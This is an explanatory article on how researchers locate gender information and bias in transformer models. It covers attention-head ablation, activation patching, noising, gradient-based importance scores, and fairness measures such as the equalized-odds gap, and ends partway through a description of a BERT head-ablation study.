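# Locating gender information in transformers by disturbing attention heads and hidden states

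## What would it mean to find gender inside a transformer?

A transformer is a neural network that processes text by moving information between the words of a passage. Most current language models are transformers. They learn patterns of gender from very large collections of human writing, which refer to a princess as "her" and use "she" for a nurse more often than "he". Some of these patterns are part of knowing English, but others can lead a model to treat women and men differently where it should not, for instance when a company uses it to sort job applicants.

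Researchers have tried to locate gender information in trained transformers by disturbing one part of the network at a time and measuring how the predictions change. They switch the part off, replace its values or add random noise. Part of their motive is to correct unfair predictions. Leteno, Gourru and colleagues (2024), in *An investigation of structures responsible for gender bias in BERT and DistilBERT*, argue that locating the mechanism behind such predictions would make it possible to develop countermeasures in the network itself.

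### The parts of a transformer

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. A token's hidden state is its vector after a given layer. The base version of BERT, which Google released in 2018, has 12 layers, and each hidden state has 768 numbers. Each of these numbers is a dimension, and any weighted combination of dimensions is a direction.

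Attention heads do the work of moving information from token to token. Every layer of BERT base has 12 of them running in parallel, which makes 144 in all. A head consists of four tables of learned weights, here Q, K, V and O. From the hidden state h of each token it computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value:

qᵢ = Q hᵢ, kᵢ = K hᵢ, vᵢ = V hᵢ

To update token i, the head compares that token's query with the key of every token j it may read from. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

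aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, 64 in BERT base. Finally the head averages the values with these weights and projects the result back to the full 768 numbers:

outputᵢ = O Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Suppose a head reads from the three tokens of "She repairs hearts" and the scaled scores are 2, 1 and 0. The attention weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so two thirds of what the head passes on comes from "She". V and O determine whether this includes gender. The head could equally be passing on that the subject is singular, or that the sentence began with a pronoun. A large attention weight on a gendered word is therefore weak evidence that the head carries gender.

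The layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the hidden state it started from. A second unit, the feed-forward network, then processes each token separately and adds its own output. Apart from some rescaling, a hidden state is thus a running sum of everything the earlier layers have added, which researchers call the residual stream. The experiments are possible because a researcher can delete one term of this sum and leave the others in place. But the results are hard to interpret, since whatever one layer adds stays available to the layers above it, and gender may be easy to read in a different layer from the one that added it. Researchers identify heads by layer and number, but heads that share a number, such as head 5 of layer 3 and head 5 of layer 4, have separate weights and no built-in relation.

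Most of these experiments use BERT and GPT-2, which differ in what they predict and which tokens their heads can attend to. BERT was trained to fill in masked words, and its heads can attend to tokens on both sides of the current one. GPT-2 predicts the next token, and its heads can attend only to the current token and earlier ones. In "The surgeon washed her hands", BERT can use "her" to update its hidden state for "surgeon", but GPT-2 can't because "her" comes later. GPT-2 comes in several sizes, from 12 layers with 12 heads each to 48 layers with 25 heads each.

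To make BERT sort texts into categories, engineers usually take the final hidden state of a special token that BERT places at the start of every text, and add one linear layer that converts its 768 numbers into a score for each category. They then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on labelled examples.

### Four claims about one classifier

Take a classifier of this kind that reads a short biography and must name the person's occupation. The standard data for the task come from De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, who collected 397,340 English biographies from the web in 28 occupations and inferred each person's gender from the pronouns. The opening sentence of each biography gives the occupation away, so the classifier sees only the rest. Now suppose a team reports that it has found gender in a particular head. That could mean any of four things:

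- Gender can be decoded from the head: its output alone is enough to tell whether the biography describes a woman or a man.
- The classifier uses the gender information there, so that altering it alters the predicted occupation.
- That use makes the predictions unfair to one gender.
- Removing the information makes the predictions fairer.

Each of these can be true while the next is false.

Researchers show that gender can be decoded from a component by training a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts gender from the component's values. A probe's accuracy is little evidence that the model uses the information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), a study of controlled synthetic tasks, reports that probes can extract a property with high accuracy even when the task does not require it. This can easily happen with biographies, because gender cues appear throughout the text. De-Arteaga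 and colleagues deleted first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mrs", then trained new classifiers to predict gender from what remained. On a sample with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, these classifiers were right 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, against 50% for random guessing.

A recent case suggests the same separation in larger models. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) signed requests for workplace letters and emails with a typically male or female name. A probe on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct recovered the gender of the name with up to 71.7% accuracy, but the name had no significant effect on the length or complexity of the replies. The comparison is loose because the replies probably came from GPT-4, not Llama. The paper attributes its results to GPT-4 unless it states otherwise.

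To show that a model uses gender information, researchers have to intervene. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from their test biographies and swapped the remaining gender words, such as "she" for "he". The predicted occupation changed for between 4.6% and 12.2% of the biographies, depending on the type of classifier. These were older, pre-transformer classifiers, but the same test can show whether a transformer as a whole responds to gender. It can't show where in the network this happens. To find that out, researchers have to alter the internal values, as *Amnesic Probing* (2020) does by removing a property from the hidden states and measuring the effect on the model's main task.

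Much use of gender is legitimate. In "Maria told Tom that she had won", a reader needs gender to work out who won. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) traces how a model continues "The princess lost" with "her", which it gives a probability of 0.586. A graph of 150 small pieces of the model's weights reproduced the prediction, but not under the harshest test, so some of the computation lay outside the graph. Nobody would want to delete this ability. Even in the biography task, using gender is not always harmful. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that one of their classifiers gave weight to the word "women" for occupations where it recognised both genders about equally well.

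Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, tested a classifier that receives the person's gender as an explicit input. It treated women and men more equally than the ordinary classifier did, and was slightly more accurate. Its training also balanced the data, so the gender input may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the result shows that a classifier that uses gender need not be less fair than one that does not.

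### The equalized-odds gap

Calling predictions unfair requires a measure. The usual one in this literature derives from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A classifier satisfies their criterion of equalized odds if, among people with the same true label, its prediction does not depend on the group they belong to. The equalized-odds gap is the distance from that ideal. For surgeons:

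gap = | P(predicted surgeon | surgeon, woman) − P(predicted surgeon | surgeon, man) |

Suppose the test data contain 50 female and 200 male surgeons, and the classifier correctly labels 30 of the women and 170 of the men. The rates are 30/50 = 0.60 and 170/200 = 0.85, so the gap is 0.25. Equalized odds also requires equal error rates for women and men who are not surgeons. Hardt and colleagues use the term "equal opportunity" for the weaker requirement that covers only actual surgeons. Many papers on biographies report only this part.

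A real classifier gave results close to those of the invented one. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that a simple model based on word counts recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier correctly identified, so a recruiter relying on it would have started with a higher proportion of men than there was among all the surgeons in the data.

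When a group is small, a single prediction can shift the gap noticeably. In the invented example, recognising one more woman moves the women's rate by 0.02, while recognising one more man moves the men's rate by only 0.005. Shen and colleagues combine the gaps of 28 occupations into a single figure by taking their root mean square, which reflects the size of the gaps. Another common figure is the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women, which tracks whether the errors follow the stereotype and can be high even when the gaps are small.

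Measuring a gap does not show what causes it. Hardt and colleagues prove that some situations differ in how the prediction depends on the group, yet no test based only on true labels, predictions and group membership can tell them apart. For example, female surgeons in the data might work more often in specialties that the classifier handles poorly. It would then miss more of them without using gender at all. To show that a given head's use of gender causes the gap, a researcher has to change the information that head carries and check whether the gap changes.

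Even then, removal may not help. Other heads may have written the same information into the residual stream, and the classifier can use their copies. Or the head may carry useful facts along with gender. Suppose switching it off leaves the classifier recognising 20 of the 50 women and 120 of the 200 men. The gap has fallen from 0.25 to 0.20, but both groups are worse off. A classifier that never predicts "surgeon" has a gap of zero. Any claim that an intervention made a model fairer should therefore include the accuracy as well as the gap.

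The experiments on biographies point in both directions. Deleting names and pronouns from the text narrowed the gaps in De-Arteaga and colleagues' classifiers at almost no cost in accuracy, although large gaps remained for some occupations. Shen and colleagues worked on the classifier's internal representation and got mixed results:

| Classifier on Bias in Bios | Gender decoded by a probe | Typical gap between women and men | Accuracy |
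|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.0% | 14.9 points | 82.3% |
| Training against a gender detector | 88.6% | 9.4 points | 81.9% |
| Training that mixes women's and men's representations | 76.3% | 15.7 points | 82.1% |
| Gender given as an input | 100% | 9.6 points | 83.7% |

The method that hid gender best barely changed the gap, and the classifier in which gender was easy to detect was almost as fair as the fairest one.

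A model can also become fairer while its hidden states still encode gender. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on a set of biographies reduced to equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell from 0.76 to 0.32, but gender remained about as easy to extract from the hidden states. When they retrained only the final classification layer, the correlation rose to 0.70. Much of the improvement had apparently come from the earlier final layer making less use of gender.

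Internal gender signals are still related to biased behaviour. For each occupation, *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) compares how closely a model's predictions follow the gender signal in its representation of a first name with how biased those predictions are. The correlation between the two measures was 0.61 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.76 in Mistral-7B, with too many exceptions to infer the bias from the signal alone.

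### Scores for models that predict words

GPT-2 does not assign occupations, so experiments on it need other measures. *Gender Bias in Transformer Models*, a 2023 survey by Nemani, Joel and colleagues, found no consensus on how to measure gender bias in transformers.

The simplest score is a ratio of two probabilities. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, give GPT-2 a prompt such as "The nurse said that" and divide the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype by the probability of the one that fits it. In their example, "he" gets 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14, where 1 would be neutral. After "The man said that", dividing the probability of "he" by that of "she" gives about 13.1. This ratio is further from 1, but favouring "he" after "the man" is correct English. The ratio measures how strongly the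 model favours one pronoun, and whether that preference is a sign of bias depends on the prompt. The ratio also doesn't show how large the probabilities are, since 0.31% and 2.24% would give 0.14 as well.

For these prompts Vig and colleagues built the Professions sentences, 17 sentence templates with 169 occupations in each, or 2,873 examples.

Two other datasets test how a model resolves pronouns. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) introduces Winogender, a set of 720 sentences about 60 occupations. In one, a paramedic treats a passenger "even though she/he/they knew it was too late". The right answer never depends on the pronoun's gender, so a system that changes its answer when the pronoun changes is relying on a stereotype. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution: Evaluation and Debiasing Methods* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduces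 WinoBias, which pairs sentences about 40 occupations so that the correct reading fits the stereotype in one version and contradicts it in the other.

Vig and colleagues adapted both sets for GPT-2 by cutting each sentence after the pronoun and comparing two endings. After "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", the ending "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse, while "was screaming" implies that "she" is the farmer. Only a few hundred examples fitted this format. Rudinger and colleagues warn that their sentences can show that a system is biased but can't prove that it is free of bias. The same is true of any test built around a list of occupations.

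StereoSet casts a wider net. Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, had crowdworkers write 16,995 items on gender, profession, race and religion, each with a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and a meaningless option. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options are "soft", "determined" and "fish". The stereotype score is the percentage of items on which the model prefers the stereotype, ideally 50. The language-modelling score is the percentage on which it prefers a meaningful option to the meaningless one, ideally 100. A combined score multiplies the two:

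combined = language-modelling score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

A model with a language-modelling score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets 90 × 40/50 = 72. The multiplication matters for disturbance experiments because a network so badly damaged that it picks at random reaches the ideal stereotype score of 50, and only its language-modelling score, also 50, shows the damage. About 2,000 of the items concern gender directly, so a change in the overall score may have little to do with gender.

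Scores like these measure associations between words, and a fall in them does not imply that the equalized-odds gap has narrowed. In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) illustrate this with an imaginary population in which southerners use "northern" as a term of complaint and northerners never use the word. A sentiment classifier will learn that "northern" is negative. Neutralising the word makes the classifier worse on southerners' texts without improving it on northerners' texts. They also compared standard bias and fairness scores across widely used language models and found no correlation between the two. Their fairness measure concerns the people who write the texts, whereas the biography gap concerns the people described, so the result does not transfer directly, but it is a reason to measure the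 outcome of interest instead of inferring it from a stereotype score.

### Gender as two categories

Nearly all of this work treats gender as binary. Bias in Bios contains only biographies that use "she" or "he", and De-Arteaga and colleagues say that this simplification "erases people who do not fit within its assumptions". *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field's test sets, lists the binary framing as one of WinoBias's limitations.

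Winogender, unlike most benchmarks, includes "they", and its results suggest that the others may miss a large difference. The neural system that Rudinger and colleagues tested linked male pronouns to the occupation 87% of the time, female pronouns 80% and neutral pronouns 36%. Some of the gap between neutral and gendered pronouns may arise because "they" can also be plural. Vig and colleagues met the same ambiguity when they repeated part of their analysis with "person" and "they", since the model may be using "they" for a group. A component that affected only "they" would leave both the he/she ratio and the gap between women and men unchanged.

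## What does each way of disturbing a component measure?

To test whether a model uses the gender information in a component, researchers run the model on a text, overwrite the component's value partway through, and let the later layers carry on from there. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of such methods, write the effect as a difference:

effect = F(with z replaced by z′) − F(with z left alone)

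Here z is the component's ordinary value, z′ is its replacement, and F is any number computed from the output, such as the probability of "she". Experiments differ mainly in their choice of z′, which determines what the effect means.

### One head under four disturbances

Consider an invented model that has to choose between "she" and "he", and suppose that a single head supplies all its information about gender. The head's output h is +1 when the right word is "she" and −1 when it is "he". In the data 30% of sentences call for "she", so the head's average output is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4. The rest of the model converts h into the log-odds of "she", the logarithm of its probability divided by that of "he":

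log-odds = 2h + 0.5

probability of "she" = 1 / (1 + exp(−log-odds))

For a "she" sentence the log-odds are 2.5, which gives "she" a probability of 0.92. The disturbances change this as follows, where ε is a random number from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

| Disturbance | Value in place of h = +1 | Log-odds of "she" | Probability of "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
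| None | +1 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Mean ablation | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.43 |
| Swapping | −1 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Noising | 1 + ε | 2.5 on average | about 0.83 on average |

For the same head, the probability falls by about 0.10 under noise and 0.74 under a swap. Zero ablation measures how much the prediction depends on the head contributing anything. The probability that remains, 0.62, comes from the constant 0.5 in the formula. Mean ablation measures how much the prediction depends on the difference between this sentence and an average one. Its result is below one half because most of the sentences in the average are "he" sentences. Swapping measures how far the prediction moves when this head alone behaves as it would for the other gender. Noising measures how sensitive the prediction is to the exact value of the head's output.

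### Zero and mean ablation

A researcher can disable an attention head by zeroing either its output or its attention weights. Leteno and colleagues zeroed the weights, which has the same effect because it makes the output zero.

Zeroing the scores from which the head computes its weights makes those weights equal, so the head still reads from every token it can attend to. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) imposes equal weights deliberately and calls this mean ablation, although the head's output still varies with the text. In "She repairs hearts", a head that took two thirds of its input from "She" would now take one third. The head can still pass on gender information, so this variant tests whether it matters where the head attends, and can't show that the head carries no gender information.

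Mean ablation in the usual sense replaces the output with its average over many texts. Unlike zeroing, this preserves whatever the head contributes to every text alike. Suppose a head outputs 4 for "she" sentences and 2 for "he" sentences, and the later layers only work properly when they receive something near 3. Zeroing the head removes both the difference between the genders and the 3 that the later layers need. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled than zero because an activation of zero has no special meaning. But the mean depends on the data. If the toy data contained equal numbers of "she" and "he" sentences, the average would be 0 and the two ablations would give the same result.

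Both methods can give the later layers values that they never received in training. The toy head only outputs +1 or −1, so neither 0 nor −0.4 occurs in normal use. The later layers may not behave sensibly on such values, so a fall in performance may mean that the ablation broke something unrelated to gender. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing models that score answers, classes zero ablation as outside the normal range by construction and suggests it when no contrasting pair of texts is available.

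### Swapping in values from another sentence

Swapping avoids much of this problem because the replacement is a value the component produces for another text. The researcher runs the model on a gender-altered sentence, saves the component's value, and inserts it into a run on the original sentence. Many papers call this activation patching.

Vig and colleagues took their version from causal mediation analysis, a method for separating the routes by which a cause produces an outcome. A drug may act on a disease directly and also cause headaches, for which patients take aspirin, which affects the disease in turn. In a language model the altered word plays the part of the drug and the component that of the aspirin. Write y for their pronoun ratio, with the pronoun that fits the stereotype in the denominator. There are three effects, each averaged over many sentences:

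- total effect = y(altered sentence) / y(original) − 1
- direct effect = y(altered sentence, component held at its original value) / y(original) − 1
- indirect effect = y(original sentence, component set to its altered value) / y(original) − 1

In the paper's example, changing "nurse" to "man" gives a total effect of 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. Localisation uses the indirect effect. In the toy model, for a sentence where "she" fits the stereotype, y is exp(−2.5), or 0.08, and the swap raises it to exp(1.5), or 4.5. The indirect effect is therefore exp(4) − 1, or about 53.6. It equals the total effect, and the direct effect is zero, because all the gender information passes through one head.

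This scale exaggerates large effects. Halving a head's effect on the log-odds from 4 to 2 would reduce its indirect effect to exp(2) − 1, or about 6.4, which is less than an eighth of its original value. An average over sentences can therefore depend heavily on a few with very large effects.

The result also depends on what the researcher swaps. For attention heads, Vig and colleagues swapped only the attention weights, which shows the effect of attending to different words. In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) swapped the heads' outputs, which also depend on the information that the heads pass on. A head that attends to the same word in both sentences would have no effect in the first kind of experiment, but it could have a large effect in the second if it passes on that word's gender.

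Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a swap traces only what differs between the two texts. Swapping between their examples, "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", can reveal components that handle the person, but not those that represent political leadership in general, because both texts involve it. This is mostly an advantage for studying gender, since grammar and topic can stay fixed. But replacing "nurse" with "man" removes the occupation as well as changing the gender, so the swap could also reveal components that respond to the loss of the occupation. Replacing "she" with "he" is a narrower change.

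### Random noise

In the toy model, noise leaves the average log-odds exactly where they were:

average of 2(1 + ε) + 0.5 = 2.5 + 2 × average of ε = 2.5

The average probability still falls, because the probability has little room to rise. When ε is +1, the log-odds rise to 4.5 and the probability rises from 0.92 to 0.99. When ε is −1, the log-odds fall to 0.5 and the probability falls to 0.62. A researcher who averaged the log-odds would therefore conclude that the head does nothing, even though it supplies all the model's information about gender. Very weak noise changes nothing, and very strong noise pushes the average probability towards one half. In a real transformer, the later layers are not linear, so noise with an average of zero can also shift the average log-odds.

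Researchers more often add noise to the input than to a head. In a method called causal tracing, they add it to the vectors of the key words, then restore one component at a time to its undisturbed value and measure how much of the correct prediction returns. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared this with replacing the key words by similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" by "The Colosseum". In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, suggesting that factual recall is concentrated there. The peak nearly vanished with word replacement, and across the paper's settings it was two to five times higher with noise. In some arithmetic tasks in another model, word replacement gave the sharper picture.

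Zhang and Nanda's experiments on GPT-2 small suggest why the methods give different results. The model had to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had identified heads that attend to the correct name and copy it. On undisturbed sentences, these heads gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads switched cleanly to the other name. When they added noise to it instead, the heads divided their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring a group of heads earlier in the model then fully repaired the prediction after word replacement but only about half repaired it after noise. Noise had apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information. Zhang and Nanda call the evidence tentative, but it is a reason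 to distrust localisation based on noise alone.

"Noising" does not always involve random numbers. Heimersheim and Nanda use it for copying a component's value from the altered text into a run on the original, and "denoising" for copying in the opposite direction. Leteno and colleagues use "noising" in the caption of a diagram of zero ablation. A report that "noising" a head lowered the probability of "she" could therefore refer to a fall to 0.83, 0.18 or 0.62 in the toy model, depending on which operation was used.

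### Gates and gradients

Disturbing every head in turn takes one run of the model per head for each text. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, introduced a cheaper estimate. They multiply the output of each head by a gate ξ:

layer output = Σₕ ξₕ × outputₕ

With every gate at 1 the model is unchanged, and setting a gate to 0 removes its head. *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning* (2023) lets the gate take any value from 0 to 1, so that a researcher can also weaken a head without removing it. The importance score of Michel and colleagues is the average size of the gradient of the loss L, the model's error on a text, with respect to the gate:

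importanceₕ = average over texts of | ∂L / ∂ξₕ |

The gradient is the rate at which the error changes as the gate begins to close. One forward pass and one backward pass compute it for every head. Taking the absolute value prevents texts on which a head helps from cancelling those on which it does harm, but a high score then doesn't show whether the head helps or harms.

The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, so it can be a poor estimate of the effect of removing a component. In the toy model, the probability of "she" for a "she" sentence changes at a rate of 0.14 per unit of the gate when the gate is fully open. Extending that slope to a closed gate predicts a fall from 0.92 to 0.78, but the probability actually falls to 0.62. The gradient underestimates the fall because the model is already confident, and the probability curve is almost flat near 1. The slope rises to 0.47 as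 the gate closes. The log-odds depend on the gate linearly, so for them the gradient predicts the effect of removal exactly.

Zhang and colleagues show in their survey that the error of such an estimate grows roughly with the square of the change. They also describe a remedy called integrated gradients, which adds up the slopes along the whole path from a baseline to the actual value. The total equals the true difference between the endpoints. In the toy model, the average slope between a closed and an open gate is 0.30, which is exactly the fall in probability. The method requires several gradient calculations instead of one, and the researcher still has to choose a baseline, so the earlier doubts about using zero still apply.

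### Heads that duplicate each other

Suppose two heads, A and B, both detect that a sentence calls for "she", and a later layer needs the signal from only one of them. Removing either head alone leaves the probability of "she" at 0.92, because the other still supplies the signal. Removing both lowers it to 0.62. An experiment that removed one head at a time would therefore give each a score of zero and miss the only two heads that carry gender.

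Michel and colleagues found that most heads seem dispensable when removed one at a time. In a translation model, removing a single head made a statistically significant difference for only 8 of the 96 heads that process the source sentence, and in four of those eight cases the translations improved. In a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from another, they could reduce any one layer to its single best head without a significant loss of accuracy.

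When heads were removed together from across the whole network, the translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% with no noticeable damage, but beyond that performance fell sharply. Many heads that had seemed unnecessary could be spared only while others remained. Deleting heads in order of their gradient score preserved performance better than ordering them by their scores from single removals.

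Swapping can expose duplicate heads if the researcher does it in both directions. Inserting head A's "he" value into a "she" sentence changes nothing while head B still signals "she". But inserting A's "she" value into a "he" sentence is enough to switch the prediction, and the same holds for B. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the first direction as a test of whether a component is necessary and the second as a test of whether it is sufficient. They also describe the opposite case, in which a later component needs both signals. Disrupting either head then breaks the behaviour, and restoring only one of them does not bring it back.

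Taking the ten heads with the highest individual scores assumes that heads act independently, as Chintam and colleagues note. A greedy search, which repeatedly adds the head that contributes most to those already chosen, accounts for interactions but must retest every remaining head at each step. It can also overlook heads A and B, since neither has any effect until the other is in the set. Chintam and colleagues instead trained a mask, a set of adjustable gates that replace many heads' outputs together. The training objective favours changing the predicted pronoun and penalises selecting many heads or altering the model's other predictions. How much interactions between heads matter for gender varies with the model and task. In the GPT-2 experiments of Vig and colleagues, the joint effect of the heads differed from the sum of their separate effects by at most 11.3%.

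### Compensation by later layers

Duplicates like A and B are always active. Some components also change their behaviour when an earlier one is disabled, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in *The Hydra Effect*, using a language model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 prompts about facts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, then compared how much the predicted word's score fell with how much that layer had directly added to it.

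After a layer was ablated, the leading word's score fell by far less than that layer had contributed. When the layer was in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the loss. Part of this came from later attention layers, which contributed more than before, and the rest from late feed-forward networks, which normally lower the leading word's score but lowered it less after the ablation. This backup behaviour appeared even though the model was trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and which some researchers had thought was the cause.

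In the toy example, the head adds 2 to the log-odds of a "she" sentence. If later layers restored 70% of that, zero ablation would lower the log-odds by only 0.6, and the probability would be 0.87 instead of 0.62.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the test to single heads and ordinary text. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it varied widely from word to word for the same head, and sometimes the prediction improved after the ablation. A researcher therefore cannot correct for self-repair by multiplying every score by a fixed factor.

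Possibly 30% of the repair came from the rescaling that a transformer applies to its hidden states. Removing a head usually makes the hidden state smaller, and the rescaling then amplifies what remains. The type of ablation affects how often this happens. For one head in a small model, on the words where it contributed most, the amplification occurred 91% of the time when the head's output was replaced with its output on unrelated text, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

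Studies from 2026 suggest that much of what looks like repair is already present before anyone disturbs the model. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some heads permanently counteract others, so when a head is removed, the heads opposing it have nothing left to counteract. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) finds both repair and this loss of opposition in Pythia-410M. As ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text were removed one by one, backup heads contributed more, and heads that had been suppressing the retrieved words gradually stopped doing so.

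*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar opposition between whole layers. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed what the previous one had written. When the researchers cancelled a layer's contribution, the next layer could switch from opposing that contribution to supplying some of it. They did not find this pattern in GPT-2, the model used in many of the gender experiments, so those experiments have one less source of compensation to account for, though others remain.

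GPT-2 small has eight known backup heads for the task with John and Mary, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests whether ablation can find them. When each head was ablated in the intact model, a backup head outranked a randomly chosen non-backup head only about 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. After the three main heads were removed, this rose to 94%. None of these studies concerns gender, but their results mean that a small effect from removing a single head is weak evidence that the model does not use that head.

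### Choosing a disturbance, a measure and a control

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend swapping over ablation in most situations, using several kinds of altered text. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words over adding noise wherever suitable replacements exist. For gender, English has many suitable pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man". Ablation is still useful to anyone who plans to delete a head permanently and needs to know what deletion does, including its effect on everything else the head contributes.

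To measure the outcome, both papers prefer the difference between two words' scores before the model converts them to probabilities. For "she" and "he", this difference is the same as the log-odds in the toy model. Its advantage is that contributions add up. If two independent heads each added 1 to the log-odds of a "she" sentence, removing one would lower the probability by 0.11 and removing both would lower it by 0.30. Because 0.30 is more than twice 0.11, the heads would seem to interact although they don't. The log-odds would fall by 1 with one head removed and by 2 with both removed.

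Measuring changes in probability can also miss heads that work against a prediction. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the correct name had a probability of 0.03 before they restored any head, so restoring a head could lower it by at most 0.03. The experiment missed one of the two heads known to work against the correct name. The same could happen with "he" after "The nurse said that", since GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of 0.031 there.

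A badly damaged model can look unbiased on both the log-odds and StereoSet's stereotype score, because damage tends to push all words towards equal probability. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the score of each word separately. A general measure such as perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, also helps to reveal the damage.

In experiments on classifiers, the equalized-odds gap can also misrepresent a head's influence because it counts predicted labels. Removing a head can lower the probability of "surgeon" from 0.70 to 0.55, a substantial effect, without changing the label or the gap. Another head may appear decisive because removing it moves a few borderline cases across the threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures for the search and accept label-based measures for confirming a result. Following that advice, a researcher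 would use probabilities or log-odds to find heads, then use the gap to test whether changing those heads makes the classifier fairer.

Finally, an effect has to be compared with a baseline. Zhang and Nanda count a head as detected if its effect is at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. This test identifies unusual heads, but if the effects of 144 heads followed a normal distribution, six or seven would pass by chance. Vig and colleagues compared effects with those in an untrained copy of GPT-2 small. This comparison can show that an effect results from training, but not that the selected heads matter more than others in the trained model.

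For that, the researcher has to disturb the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same way, preferably in the same layers, and repeat the draw often enough to see how much the results vary. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* made three random draws each of four, six and eight heads per layer, but each layer had only eight heads, so the three draws of eight were identical.

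## What happened when BERT's attention heads were switched off one at a time?

Leteno and colleagues looked for the source of unfair predictions in a BERT classifier that assigns occupations to biographies. They compared its layers after two kinds of fine-tuning, then zeroed its attention heads and recorded how the gap between women and men changed. They concluded that BERT does not encode gender bias in any specific layer or head. The experiments are too coarse to establish this, especially for single heads, because each ablation removed twelve heads at once.

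### Balanced and imbalanced training data

The data were a subset of Bias in Bios, with 217,197 biographies in 28 occupations. The occupations differ greatly in size and in the proportion of women. Professors account for 32.23% of the biographies, and 44.88% of the professors are women. Paralegals account for 0.44% of the biographies, and 84.17% of the paralegals are women.

Leteno and colleagues made two smaller datasets from this one. For the balanced set, they removed biographies of the more common gender in each occupation until there were as many women as men. For the imbalanced set, they kept the original proportions but removed biographies of both genders to match the balanced set's size, because the amount of data might also affect a model's fairness. The full data contain about 804 female and 151 male paralegals, so the balanced set would have 151 of each and the imbalanced set about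 254 women and 48 men.

The researchers fine-tuned BERT on 70% of each set. The average equalized-odds gap across the occupations was 0.13 with balanced data and 0.42 with imbalanced data.

Chance contributes to any gap in a small occupation. If the other 30% of each set served as test data, the balanced test had about 45 paralegals of each gender, and the imbalanced one had about 76 women and 14 men. A classifier that recognised 60% of paralegals of each gender in the long run would show an average gap of 0.08 in the balanced test and 0.11 in the imbalanced one. That difference is far too small to explain a rise from 0.13 to 0.42, so the proportions of women and men in the fine-tuning data almost certainly affected the gap.

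Leteno and colleagues do not think balancing is enough. A gap remained after balancing, and nobody can keep dividing a dataset into ever smaller groups, such as women of colour, to balance them all. They therefore looked inside the network.

### Comparing the models layer by layer

If imbalanced data make BERT unfair by changing a particular layer, that layer should differ between models fine-tuned on imbalanced and balanced data. But two models fine-tuned on the same data also differ, because fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the texts. Leteno and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of models fine-tuned on the same kind of data, and averaged the results over five random seeds. A layer would be suspect if it differed more between the two kinds of model than within one kind.

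They compared attention with a measure called Jensen-Shannon divergence. A head's attention weights for a token form a probability distribution over the tokens it reads from. For the same token, two models give two distributions, P and Q. The measure compares each with their average, R:

R = (P + Q) / 2

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖R) + ½ KL(Q‖R)

KL(P‖R) = Σⱼ Pⱼ log₂(Pⱼ / Rⱼ)

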